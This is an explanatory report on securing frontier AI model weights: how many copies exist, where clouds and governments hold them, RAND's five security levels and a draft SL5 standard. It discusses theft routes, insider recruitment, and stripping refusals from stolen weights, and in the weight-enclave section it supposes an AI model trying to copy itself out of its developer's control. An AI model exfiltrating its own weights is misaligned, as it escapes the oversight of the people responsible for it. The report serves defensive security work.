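# Limiting the copies and locations of frontier AI model weights, and who pays to secure them

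## Model weights, copies and security levels

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. To train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, a program feeds it enormous amounts of text and repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the weights to improve the model's predictions. To answer a question, the model turns the text into numbers and combines them with its weights through many multiplications and additions, producing the answer one fragment of text at a time. The weights are stored as ordinary files, and anyone with those files and enough suitable chips can run the model.

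The companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models, called developers here, mostly keep the weight files to themselves and sell access over the internet. People disagree about how many copies of the weights should exist, in how many places and within reach of how many people, and about the linked question of who should pay to protect them.

### What a thief gains

Much of the vocabulary of both disputes comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study that Sella Nevo and five colleagues wrote for RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States. They focused on the weights because these files are the finished product of a developer's spending on chips, data and research. By the estimates they collected, training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand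 tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of a word). At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output from a model that somebody else had trained. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

A thief who has the weights still needs chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. RAND treated neither as much of an obstacle. Far more people in a company need to know the architecture than need the weights, it is simple enough for an engineer to remember, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weight files.

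The gain from stealing weights is limited. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) compare stolen weights with stolen research know-how. A thief can use weights immediately, without further research. Know-how can help a thief build one model after another, but only if the thief also has the chips, data and engineers. Stolen weights therefore save the thief the cost of developing one model, which will become outdated as developers release better ones. The files may also reveal something about the methods used to build that model.

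Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes the developer's supervision. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), reported that Anthropic had banned accounts that used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could spot and ban these accounts because Claude runs on a system the company oversees, but a thief can run a stolen copy on their own machines without an account. Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, but whoever holds the weights can alter them to remove this safeguard. *AI Security Priorities* describes a scenario in which a thief strips out the refusals and redistributes the unrestricted model at scale.

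The owner of stolen model weights cannot take them back, or change the stolen copy the way it could change a stolen password. Copying a file leaves the original where it was, so a developer may not notice the theft. By 2024, a leak had put at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, permanently beyond its owner's control. RAND cited press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

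### Four things to count

Limiting the copies of a model may mean limiting any of four quantities. The most literal is the number of stored copies, meaning complete sets of weights in files on disk. The second is the number of loaded copies, which are complete sets in the memory of the chips running the model. The third is the number of sites, the physical facilities that hold at least one stored or loaded copy. The fourth is the number of people and programs with access to the weights.

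The numbers of loaded copies, stored copies and buildings can differ widely. In an invented example, a model has 2 trillion weights, each stored in one byte, so its files fill 2 terabytes and fit on a consumer disk drive. No single chip has room for that much, so the developer splits the weights across 16 chips, with 125 gigabytes on each, that run the model together. A fleet of 100,000 chips makes 6,250 such groups, which hold 6,250 loaded copies totaling 12.5 petabytes. The whole fleet could be in five buildings, each loading all its machines from a single stored copy, for a total of five stored copies.

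The number of loaded copies also depends heavily on engineering choices. If the developer compresses each weight to half a byte, a copy fits on 8 chips and the same fleet holds 12,500 loaded copies. If it spreads each copy over 64 chips instead, the number drops to about 1,560. Neither change affects the buildings, the staff or the files on disk. A cap on loaded copies would therefore mostly regulate how engineers distribute a model across chips, and a developer that met the cap by switching chips off would serve fewer customers.

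Stored copies are much easier to cut. In the example, keeping one per site and one backup would make six, and deleting a forgotten seventh on a research server costs almost nothing. The number of sites is harder to reduce, at least quickly. It depends on where a developer can find buildings and electricity for its chips, and on its contracts with hosting partners, the cloud and data-centre companies whose machines run many of the models. A developer can decline to add a sixth site, but if its chips are evenly spread, closing one of the five means finding room for 20,000 chips elsewhere.

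Experts disagree about whether developers must sharply limit the number of people with access to model weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that many people end up with access because building a large model takes many teams. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts that number aggressively, for instance to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They may disagree partly because they mean different things by "access". Most work with a model does not require permission to read the weight files in full, so a developer can let staff query the model through software that does not reveal the weights. Engineers who work this way still have access to the model but cannot easily copy it.

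*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a recent draft standard, combines these limits. It would confine every system that needs direct access to the most sensitive weights, whether to train the model, run it or study its internals, to an isolated zone called a weight enclave. Each enclave would have to sit inside a single facility. Other staff would work on a wider network that has no connection to the outside world and may span several facilities. The standard would reduce the number of programs and people with direct access to the weights, but a developer that complied could still have more than one enclave, with thousands of loaded copies inside them.

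### Five attackers, five security levels

The "SL5" in that title is the highest level on a scale that RAND introduced in 2024. People now commonly use the scale when arguing about how well a developer protects its weights. RAND sorted attackers' operations into five classes of "operational capacity", according to the people, time, money and prior access behind them, and defined a security level to counter each class. The table condenses the definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them.

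| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal attack tools, no access |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has less money and skill but legitimate access |
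| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the power to intercept communications |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

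Each level includes the measures of the ones below it. The step from SL2 to SL3 matters more than the labels suggest because SL3 is the first level that addresses insiders, people with legitimate access who steal or help others steal. RAND called them one of the biggest risks to a system that stops at SL2. The operations that SL4 and SL5 address differ as much in frequency as in skill. The leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred operations of the SL4 kind a year, while the SL5 kind covers only the handful that a state cares about most.

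RAND's claims also become weaker at the higher levels. A system at SL1 or SL3 can "likely" thwart its class of attacker. At SL4 it can likely thwart "most" standard operations, and at SL5 one "could plausibly" claim that it thwarts most top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a non-profit task force, founded in March 2025, that wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They keep RAND's description of the attacker almost word for word, and one of their main use cases is a developer close to fully automating AI research.

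### How RAND arrived at the levels

The scale rests mostly on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 31 or 32 people (its report gives both figures): security staff and other senior staff from frontier AI companies, government national security specialists, security experts from the wider industry, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. The team used these interviews and a review of published sources to list 38 routes by which someone might steal weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software and bribery to armed break-in and military takeover. One of the 38 is the existence of additional, less secure copies. The team included a route if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the route was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

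The experts then scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. In one example from RAND's (2024) press release for the study, an amateur has less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state has more than an 80 percent chance. Eight routes looked infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger classes. Finally, the team assigned each defensive measure to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the route it blocks, and revised the assignments with the experts over several rounds.

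These scores describe a single attempt against an average technology company with only basic protection, so they overstate an attacker's chance of success against a well-defended developer and understate it where the attacker can try many times. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and the published figures are what the team called a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a calculated average. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but agreed less on the higher levels. Views on the top two ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would already stop everyone to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Claims that a developer needs or has SL4 therefore rest on less agreement about the term than the numbering implies.

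RAND described its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", meant to inform security teams rather than overrule them. There was no certification for SL3, and the levels do not specify which of them a given model requires. The task force has drafted something closer to a standard for the top level, written as additions to a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that many high-security organisations already use. The draft is still at version 0.1 and lists several of its central requirements as open questions.

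### How far to limit copies, and who pays

Both disputes concern closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Once a developer publishes a model's weights for download, as Meta and many Chinese companies have done, guarding any particular copy is pointless, and RAND left such models out for that reason. They still affect how much a theft of closed weights matters. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best downloadable models tend to trail the closed frontier by only several months. If that holds, a thief who takes closed weights gains a lead of months over what anyone can download. The harm the thief could do in that time depends on what the newest models can do that the older ones cannot.

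There are broadly three positions on the first dispute. Some people want developers to cut the number of stored copies, sites and people with access as far as the work allows. Others accept many copies and want to protect each one where it runs, with hardware that hides the weights even from the machine's owner. A third group thinks the benefits of wide distribution, including to sites abroad, are worth the added exposure.

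The second dispute arises because the developer does not bear the whole loss from a theft. It has a reason to spend something on security, since a theft would reduce the commercial value of its model. But if a hostile state or a criminal group uses the stolen copy, much of the damage falls on people who had no say in the developer's security. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and a company that weighs only its own losses will tend to spend too little on preventing it. One remedy is to make developers and their hosting partners pay for more protection than they would choose. Another is public money, and *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, proposes a national effort to bring American AI systems up to the top of the scale.

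The cost of securing model weights depends partly on how many sites hold them. A developer or its host has to pay for guards, shielded rooms and vetted technicians at every site, but it pays largely once for better-designed software to handle the weights.

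## Where copies of frontier weights are held, and why there are many

The number of copies of a model's weights grows at almost every stage of the model's life. At several stages, a company other than the developer owns the machines that hold the copies.

### From training run to backup

Training a frontier model occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and some of them fail. The training program therefore saves a complete copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, to disk at regular intervals so that engineers can restart from the latest one. A hypothetical 90-day run that saves every hour would produce 2,160 checkpoints. If the developer kept only one a day, 90 copies would remain, and the last few would be nearly as good as the finished model.

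Developers do much of their computing at sites they run with a partner. Help Net Security, in *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, reported researchers' estimates for two such sites. Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws about 751 megawatts. OpenAI and Oracle's site in Texas draws about 295 megawatts. The estimates cover chips, power and water, so they do not show which models' weights are held at either site.

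The first long training run produces a model that predicts text but is not yet a useful product. Research teams copy it to other clusters, train it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and test the results. Each variant they save in full is another complete set of weights. Some copies have ended up on much less protected machines. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of the SL5 task force, said that developers still sometimes kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected them to move the weights back into data centres. She named no company and gave no numbers, and practice may have changed since.

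Staff usually use a finished model before the public does, through copies loaded on machines that the developer owns or rents. After public release, the developer loads more copies, on its own machines or a hosting partner's, so that enough groups of chips are running the model to meet demand. A careful developer also keeps a backup in another building, because a fire or a mistaken deletion could otherwise destroy the model. A backup needs no chips and can stay offline.

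Keeping older models on sale adds to the number of copies, because each model's weights must be stored and loaded separately. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, a guide for customers who buy Claude through Microsoft, lists 18 Claude models, only two of them marked as deprecated.

### Models sold through another company's cloud

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to models that other companies trained. The customer sends requests and receives answers but not the weights. Whether the cloud company gets the weights depends on its arrangement with the developer.

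Amazon's arrangement is the clearest. Its cloud division, AWS, sells models through a service called Bedrock, which runs in many "regions", each a cluster of data centres. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS keeps one account in each region for each model provider. The provider delivers its model to AWS, which copies the provider's software for running it into that account. AWS owns and operates the account, and the provider has no access to it. A developer that sells through Bedrock therefore hands its weights to another company. AWS states these terms as a general rule and does not say whether any developer has negotiated an exception.

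OpenAI (2026) announced a limited preview of its models on Bedrock in April 2026. Amazon (2026) says the GPT-5.6 models followed in July and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, on 8 September. Amazon advertises hardware-enforced "zero operator access at the chip" for GPT-5.6. If that works as described, Amazon's staff cannot see what is on a chip while it processes a request. This promise is narrower than one to protect the weight files wherever AWS stores them.

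Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud well before Amazon did. Customers there also buy only access to the models. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* (2025) noted that the Azure service had no on-premises version. This does not show how Microsoft and OpenAI divide control of the machines.

A cloud company can list a model in its catalogue without holding the model's weights. Microsoft, for example, offers Claude with two kinds of hosting, and Anthropic operates the service in both. In the first, the model runs on Azure machines, which Microsoft owns. In the second, it runs on what Anthropic calls its own infrastructure, which could include rented machines. Only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models are available on Azure machines, so a customer who buys a Mythos or Fable model through Microsoft gets answers from weights held elsewhere.

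### Copies on customers' premises

Google lets customers run Gemini, its main family of models, in their own buildings. TechTarget called Gemini 2.5 Pro the first proprietary frontier model available this way, and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic did not then offer their latest models on-premises. Google made the service generally available in August 2025. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* named three Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the first users.

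*New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes the two forms in which Google sells the service. The air-gapped form has no outside connection and runs on hardware that Google supplies. The connected form runs on the customer's own hardware, under software that Google manages. Partners can also host the service. Cirrascale, an American cloud company, offers Gemini from its own data centres.

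With the connected form, a developer can send weights to someone else's building and still keep some control over them. The customer buys a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, built to Google's exact specifications, and a Google technician installs the software on site. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, sealed-off areas of the server that are meant to be unreadable even to its owner. Google also checks continually over the internet that the server is running the approved software. If contact fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns, according to Google Cloud.

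Under this arrangement, Google gives up possession of the weights but tries to stop the customer from reading or copying them. The 30-minute cut-off cannot work on an air-gapped server, which has no outside connection. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google's on-premises platform supports confidential computing on both processors and AI chips, so an air-gapped server could still hide the weights from its owner, but Google could not shut it down remotely.

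Customers do not necessarily get Google's best model. The documentation for the connected form lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model from 2025, although Sambi announced a preview of newer Flash models in April 2026. A thief who broke into one of these servers might therefore get a model much less capable than the one Google guards most closely.

### Copies for governments

Much government use requires no extra copy of the weights. In August 2026, US agencies gained access to GPT-5.6 through ChatGPT Enterprise, a hosted service with federal security authorisation (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). Classified networks, however, are closed to the public internet, so using a model there requires putting a copy on machines inside the network.

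Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, has run an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer, Venado. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, OpenAI committed to working with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado for researchers from Los Alamos and two other laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by August 2025 Venado had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3. At least one copy of o3's weights was therefore loaded on government hardware in a government facility.

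In February 2026, Claude was the only major chatbot on the US military's classified networks, where it was available through third-party providers, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, partly on the claim that the company could still access its models after delivery. Anthropic replied that it had no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed a model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). In August, a federal judge found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" such access and noted that the government had backed away from its claim (*Anthropic v. DoW summary judgment order*, 2026). This finding is stronger evidence than a company's own description because neither side disputed the point by then. It establishes that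 Anthropic cannot control the deployed model, but not whether the weights are on a contractor's machines or the government's.

OpenAI claims to have kept more control. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a "cloud-only" deployment on classified networks. OpenAI runs and updates the software that screens how people use the model, and staff with security clearances stay involved. The company has also ruled out installing the model on "edge devices", meaning machines in the field such as drones. It does not say who owns the data centre that hosts the model. OpenAI published this account to defend a disputed contract, and nobody outside the arrangement can easily check it.

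More classified copies are likely. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to deploy their technology on classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Some of these companies, such as Oracle, mainly supply machines, so the number of companies doesn't show how many sets of weights are involved. Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released no meaningful information about the contractual limits on misuse. In July the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos announced plans to run CoreWeave's AI cloud in data centres accredited for secret intelligence work, according to Constantin's *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (2026).

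The Pentagon has also discussed letting developers train models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to bring a copy of a model into an accredited data centre and train it on material such as surveillance reports. Training would write some of that material into the weights, so the military version would have to stay on classified systems, with its own backups, even after the developer had retired the original.

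### Why one site is not enough

Limited computing capacity is probably the main reason weights are held in many places. A popular model needs more chips than a developer can find in one place, so requests go wherever chips are free. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 was available in one AWS region and GPT-5.4 in two, all in the United States, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI models now available on Amazon Web Services*. By mid-August AWS was automatically routing requests for GPT-5.6 across several regions. AWS charges customers less per token if they let it use any commercial region where the model is available, according to its *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026). The discount gives customers a reason to accept the wider spread of weights.

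Developers also put their weights on several clouds to win customers. Many companies already have a contract with one cloud provider and security controls their staff know how to use. OpenAI presented its arrival on AWS as a way for customers to use its models under controls they already trust, and Amazon lets customers count their spending on OpenAI's models towards existing AWS commitments. A developer that kept its weights off a second or third cloud would lose some of these customers to competitors.

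Data-residency rules require an organisation to keep certain data within a country or region. The rules apply to the customer's data, but the model processing that data has to run inside the border too, so a copy of its weights must be there. Claude on Azure has a United States zone but no European one, and InfoQ (2026) quoted a consultant who said a large Dutch bank would not allow Claude through Microsoft for that reason. This is a single anonymous anecdote, but it shows the commercial pressure on Anthropic to run copies in Europe.

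Response time is a weaker reason for extra sites. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip to a data centre 5,000 kilometres away adds at least 50 milliseconds. Someone waiting several seconds for a long answer would not notice the delay, but a factory that uses a model to monitor its machines might. Sambi quotes the chief executive of Samsung SDS, who gave avoiding cloud delays as one benefit of running Gemini locally.

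A second site also keeps the service running if the first fails. In March 2026 Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Help Net Security reported that the damage caused regional outages. A developer needs spare capacity in at least one other place to guard against such outages, but that alone would not justify dozens of sites.

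### Restricted release and restricted copies

According to R&D World (2026), developers began withholding their most capable models from the general public in April 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI limited models that were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws to approved users. This limits who may query the models, but not where their weights are held or who can reach the files. Restricting copies would limit those, and a developer can do so with or without restricting release.

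Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and more than 40 other organisations. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more, from over 15 countries, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. This roughly quadrupled the number of organisations allowed to use the model, but they all query it over a network, so Anthropic did not need to add any sites unless it ran short of chips.

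Although Claude Mythos Preview had a short list of users, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offered them access through Anthropic's own service and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If AWS's general rule applied, Amazon held a set of the weights in every region where it ran the model. Amazon handled the model more narrowly than GPT-5.6, in that AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists no option for routing requests between regions. Without that option, it is easier to keep the model in a few regions, but AWS does not present its absence as a security measure or promise to limit the number of regions.

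OpenAI's restricted cyber models may not all have different weights from its public models. Amazon sells two of the restricted models to approved customers. GPT-5.6 Cyber is "purpose-trained", so it has its own weights, which OpenAI and Amazon could guard separately. The other is GPT-5.6 Sol, a model anyone can buy, with its safeguards adjusted for defensive security work. If only the filters around the model were adjusted, the restricted and public versions share the same weights, and a thief who stole the public version would also have the restricted one.

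OpenAI reserves GPT-6 Astra's full cyber features for vetted users, and the version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests. If those refusals come from filters or from training that a thief could undo, every site that serves the public version, including Amazon's, holds weights with most of the cyber capabilities that the vetting is meant to restrict.

### What the companies' documents leave out

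Under AWS's rule of a separate account in each region, a model that runs in five regions needs at least five stored copies at Amazon alone. In June the minimum was one copy for GPT-5.5 and two for GPT-5.4. The true numbers could be higher, because AWS does not say how many times it duplicates the files within a region or how many of a region's buildings run the model.

Anthropic's guide to Claude on Microsoft's cloud explains whose infrastructure handles a request, but not how many sites are involved. Google's documentation specifies one server for each connected installation of Gemini but doesn't give the number of installations. The companies wrote these documents for customers, who mostly want to know where their prompts go and who can read them, so the documents cover prompts and answers in detail but barely mention the weights.

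None of the three gives the number of employees, at the developer or the host, who can read a full set of weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted that number cut to the low tens. Where a hosting partner holds its own copy, the partner's administrators also count towards the total, and a developer that had cut its own list to 20 people might not know how many more people had access at the partner.

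## The case for few copies, few sites and few people with access

People who want to limit copies argue that a developer cannot protect a copy it has lost track of. Encryption, access logs and alarms work only on the machines where they are set up. If a researcher copied the weights to another server and forgot about them, that server probably has none of these protections. RAND therefore called gathering all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems "a prerequisite for many other forms of security and control".

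### Why one forgotten copy matters

Every copy of a model is equally useful to a thief, who will go for the easiest one to steal, so a developer's protection is only as good as that of its most exposed copy. RAND warned that a thief can take the weights from a less secure extra copy even if security is otherwise comprehensive, and that spending more against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. For example, doubling the guards at a data centre does not protect a copy on a test server in an office.

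Neglected machines and careless storage have caused serious breaches at other companies. RAND traced the breach of LastPass, which stores customers' passwords, to a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years. RAND also cited a 2023 news report that Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, equal in size to 19 copies of the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example. A stray copy of a frontier model's weights would be open to the same kinds of mistake, although neither incident was a theft of such weights.

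Central control also makes a theft easier to notice. If the rules allow the weights in only four places, a copy anywhere else is a warning, and the security team does not have to work out whether someone had a good reason to make it. RAND suggested planting a fake set of weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has access to, with an alarm that goes off if anyone opens the files. Many of the experts thought such decoys were ineffective.

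Limiting the number of people with access helps for a similar reason, since anyone who can read the weight files could steal them or be targeted by a thief. RAND's experts gave a crime syndicate or an industrial spy a 60 to 80 percent chance of getting an insider's help through bribery or persuasion, and the same chance through threats. They thought planting a candidate in a job was harder, with a chance of no more than 20 percent for those attackers, 40 to 60 percent for leading state-backed groups and over 80 percent for the most capable states. The odds should be lower against a developer that vets its staff carefully.

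Recruiters can hide who they work for. One might pose as a campaigner for openness to approach an employee who thinks the company is too secretive. A shorter access list gives recruiters fewer targets and lets the developer check each person more thoroughly. At SL3, RAND would have everyone with access to the weights screened extensively every six months, which is far more practical for 50 people than for 1,000. But a short list also makes each person on it a more valuable target. At SL5, RAND would have them receive physical protection, such as security guards, and counterintelligence support.

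Cutting the number of copies protects a finished model much better than it protects the knowledge of how to build the next one. RAND points out in a later study of research know-how that a developer can centralise weights, whereas know-how is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

### What RAND would require at each level

RAND's 2024 study recommends stricter limits on copies at higher security levels (SLs). At SL1, a developer would keep most copies in a cloud company's data centres but could have others elsewhere. SL2 would confine the weights to servers with encryption and access control, so a developer that still kept them on researchers' laptops, as Thiergart described in 2025, would not meet it.

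RAND's detailed SL2 measures let researchers copy the weights to other servers on the company's network to work on them, so a developer could comply without knowing how many copies it has. Every copy must meet the same requirements, and the developer must either prevent copies that don't or regularly search its network for them. The full development team can keep its access. RAND's summary of SL2 is stricter and calls for centralising all copies.

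At SL3, however, the developer would keep the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations. Training, research and the public service could each have a separate copy, but employees could not simply make another. The machines holding the weights could not run less secure software or serve other organisations at the same time. If a cloud company owned the machines, it would have to keep them in a part of its network reserved for sensitive data.

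A developer sometimes has a good reason to make a new full copy, such as opening a data centre. At SL3, several people would have to approve each request, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. They would approve a fixed number of copies in advance, and the developer would record and monitor the copying.

RAND also proposed limits on the number of people at SL3, with a different limit for each kind of access:

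- Up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights, in a system that restricts how much data they can take out.
- Up to 50 could work with the weights directly, on an isolated network in a room that nobody may bring electronic devices into or take them out of.
- Up to 20 could make copies.

The groups could overlap, so if all three were full, between 100 and 170 people would have some form of access. Ordinary users who only send questions to the model would not count. These round numbers probably reflect the experts' rough judgement of what is workable.

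RAND's SL3 measures include a ban on third-party services having access to the weights, which conflicts with how developers now sell their models. RAND does allow cloud storage at this level, so a hosting partner may own the machines. Read literally, though, the ban rules out Amazon's general arrangement for Bedrock, in which Amazon holds and runs the developer's model. A developer might answer that a host has no real access if the hardware hides the weights from the host. People who accept many copies rely heavily on this argument.

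At SL4, the weights could exist only in protected setups that were physically separate from the outside world except for a few tightly defined connections. A setup could be as small as one device or as large as a data centre, and RAND allowed several, each with its own copy. RAND suspected that no standard cloud service could meet these requirements, though a more specialised one might. At the least, the developer's hardware would need a separate room. Guards and digital systems would have to stop any one person, or any two acting together, from getting in without further approval.

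RAND did not cap the number of sites at any level. "A small number" at SL3 could mean three or ten, and SL4 allows several. Even at SL5, RAND expected models in everyday use to run on many sealed devices that can answer questions but cannot release the weights, although it knew of no such device. The study therefore strongly supports tracking every copy and restricting who can make more, but only weakly supports a particular limit on sites. Someone who wants a limit of one or two sites has to argue that each additional site adds too much risk or costs too much to protect.

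### One facility for each weight enclave

In their draft SL5 standard of March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues describe an air-gapped network that could connect several data centres and offices, including an office in a city such as San Francisco, over encrypted links. Traffic would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers at each end of a link, so that a flaw in one product would not expose the traffic. Every place with access to the network would be a "red zone", built to standards that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where they handle highly classified information.

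The weight enclaves, the isolated zones that hold the weights, would run only code that had passed testing and carried an approved digital signature. Researchers would have to develop code on the wider network and submit it for approval, because they could not write it interactively inside an enclave.

This separation would apply to AI models as well as people. Thiergart and colleagues expect models to write and run research experiments and would keep those experiments outside the enclaves. They treat a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat. If a developer uses AI systems to do its engineering, its access list for the weights therefore needs to include any program with permission to read the files.

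Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, so a developer might have several, but it could not connect them directly over a network. Each enclave would also have an output limit, a cap on how much data can leave. Anything larger, including the weights, would have to travel on encrypted physical media such as disk drives. Two authorised people would have to approve any operation on the weights, and at least one would need the highest of the draft's five clearances.

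With this arrangement, an attacker who took over one enclave could not move straight on to the next. Copying a model to another site would also become a rare event that people could plan and supervise. An attacker could target a fast permanent link at any hour, but could intercept a drive only while someone was carrying it. The drive would still need protection in transit, and a developer that updated its models every day would need to send couriers often.

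The draft sets no maximum number of enclaves, but its staffing rules would make it difficult to run many. Two authorised people must be present in a red zone at all times. Staffing one zone around the clock would take 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time jobs. Five such zones would need about 42 people, before allowing for holidays or illness. These people would not necessarily have permission to read the weights, but they would work near the machines and each would need vetting for the highest clearance. A developer that adds sites will therefore find it hard to limit the number of people it has to trust.

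A developer also could not sell a model to the public from this network, which has no outside connections and is meant for training models and using them inside the company. Thiergart and colleagues argue that once a developer is close to automating AI research, its best models will be worth more for that research than for serving customers. If they are right, keeping such a model in one or two places might cost the developer relatively little revenue. Today's developers still earn money by selling their leading models through several clouds, so the draft fits an unreleased research model much better than one already sold to the public.

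### Training across several sites

The ban on fast links between enclaves would most hinder a developer that wants to train one model at several sites. In one common method, each site has a copy of the model and processes different text. At each step, every site calculates how the weights should change. The sites then combine their results so that they all start the next step from identical weights.

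The set of proposed changes, called a gradient, contains one number for every weight, so it is roughly as large as the model. A link that can send a full gradient every few seconds could therefore send out the weights just as quickly. An output limit low enough to prevent theft of the weights would also prevent this kind of training.

At one byte per number, each site training the model with 2 trillion weights would produce 2 terabytes of changes per step. If a step took 10 seconds, the sites would need to exchange these changes 8,640 times a day, or 777,600 times in a 90-day run. A courier carrying the drives once a day would allow only 90 exchanges. Between deliveries, the copies would diverge as each learned from different text, so the developer would need a training method that could combine them without losing much of what each had learned.

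Thiergart and colleagues recognise that their rule might make training across sites infeasible, or at least require methods very different from current practice. They suggest one speculative workaround: using daily deliveries for reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. They do not report testing this idea.

They also list the rule itself as an open question, because they do not know whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a highly capable state, even with several encryption devices in a row. They might relax the rule if someone showed that it was possible. Otherwise, a developer would need to fit each training run into one facility, unless it found a method that worked with deliveries. This would favour developers with access to very large sites, such as Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana. The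 draft also leaves open whether an enclave needs a separate rack, room or building.

Using a finished model at several sites is much easier than training one across them. Each site can run its own copy without exchanging any data with the others, so a courier needs to visit only when the developer releases a new version. A developer could train in one large enclave and deliver the finished model to a few smaller ones.

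### How a developer would reduce its copies

Many developers could delete a lot of stored copies without closing a site. Suppose a developer serves its model from five buildings, with one stored copy in each. It also has an offline backup, a forgotten copy on a research server and 90 checkpoints from training, for a total of 97 complete sets of weights. Deleting the forgotten copy and all but the last three checkpoints would leave nine sets and would not affect customers.

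The developer first needs an inventory. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, a RAND guide by Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), recommends that an organisation keep a central inventory of the models it has in production and control who can reach them. It also advises that only authorised users have network access for storing and transferring weights. A frontier developer's list of production models would miss most of the 97 sets in the example, so its inventory would also have to cover checkpoints, research versions, backups and copies that hosting partners hold.

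Frontier weights are so large that a company should be able to find an unexplained copy on its own network fairly easily. A search based only on file size could still miss copies that engineers have compressed or split across several machines. RAND noted that models still perform decently with each weight compressed to half a byte, which shrinks the example model from 2 terabytes to 1. The developer can search a partner's systems only with the partner's permission, so it may have to rely on the partner's records for those copies.

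The next step is to delete copies. Some deletions will be unpopular, since researchers use old checkpoints to return to an earlier stage of training and try something different. A developer that has encrypted each copy with a separate key can make a copy unreadable by destroying its key, but it first needs to check that the backup does not depend on the same key. Under RAND's SL5 measures, a lost key could not be recovered, so a mistake could destroy the model permanently.

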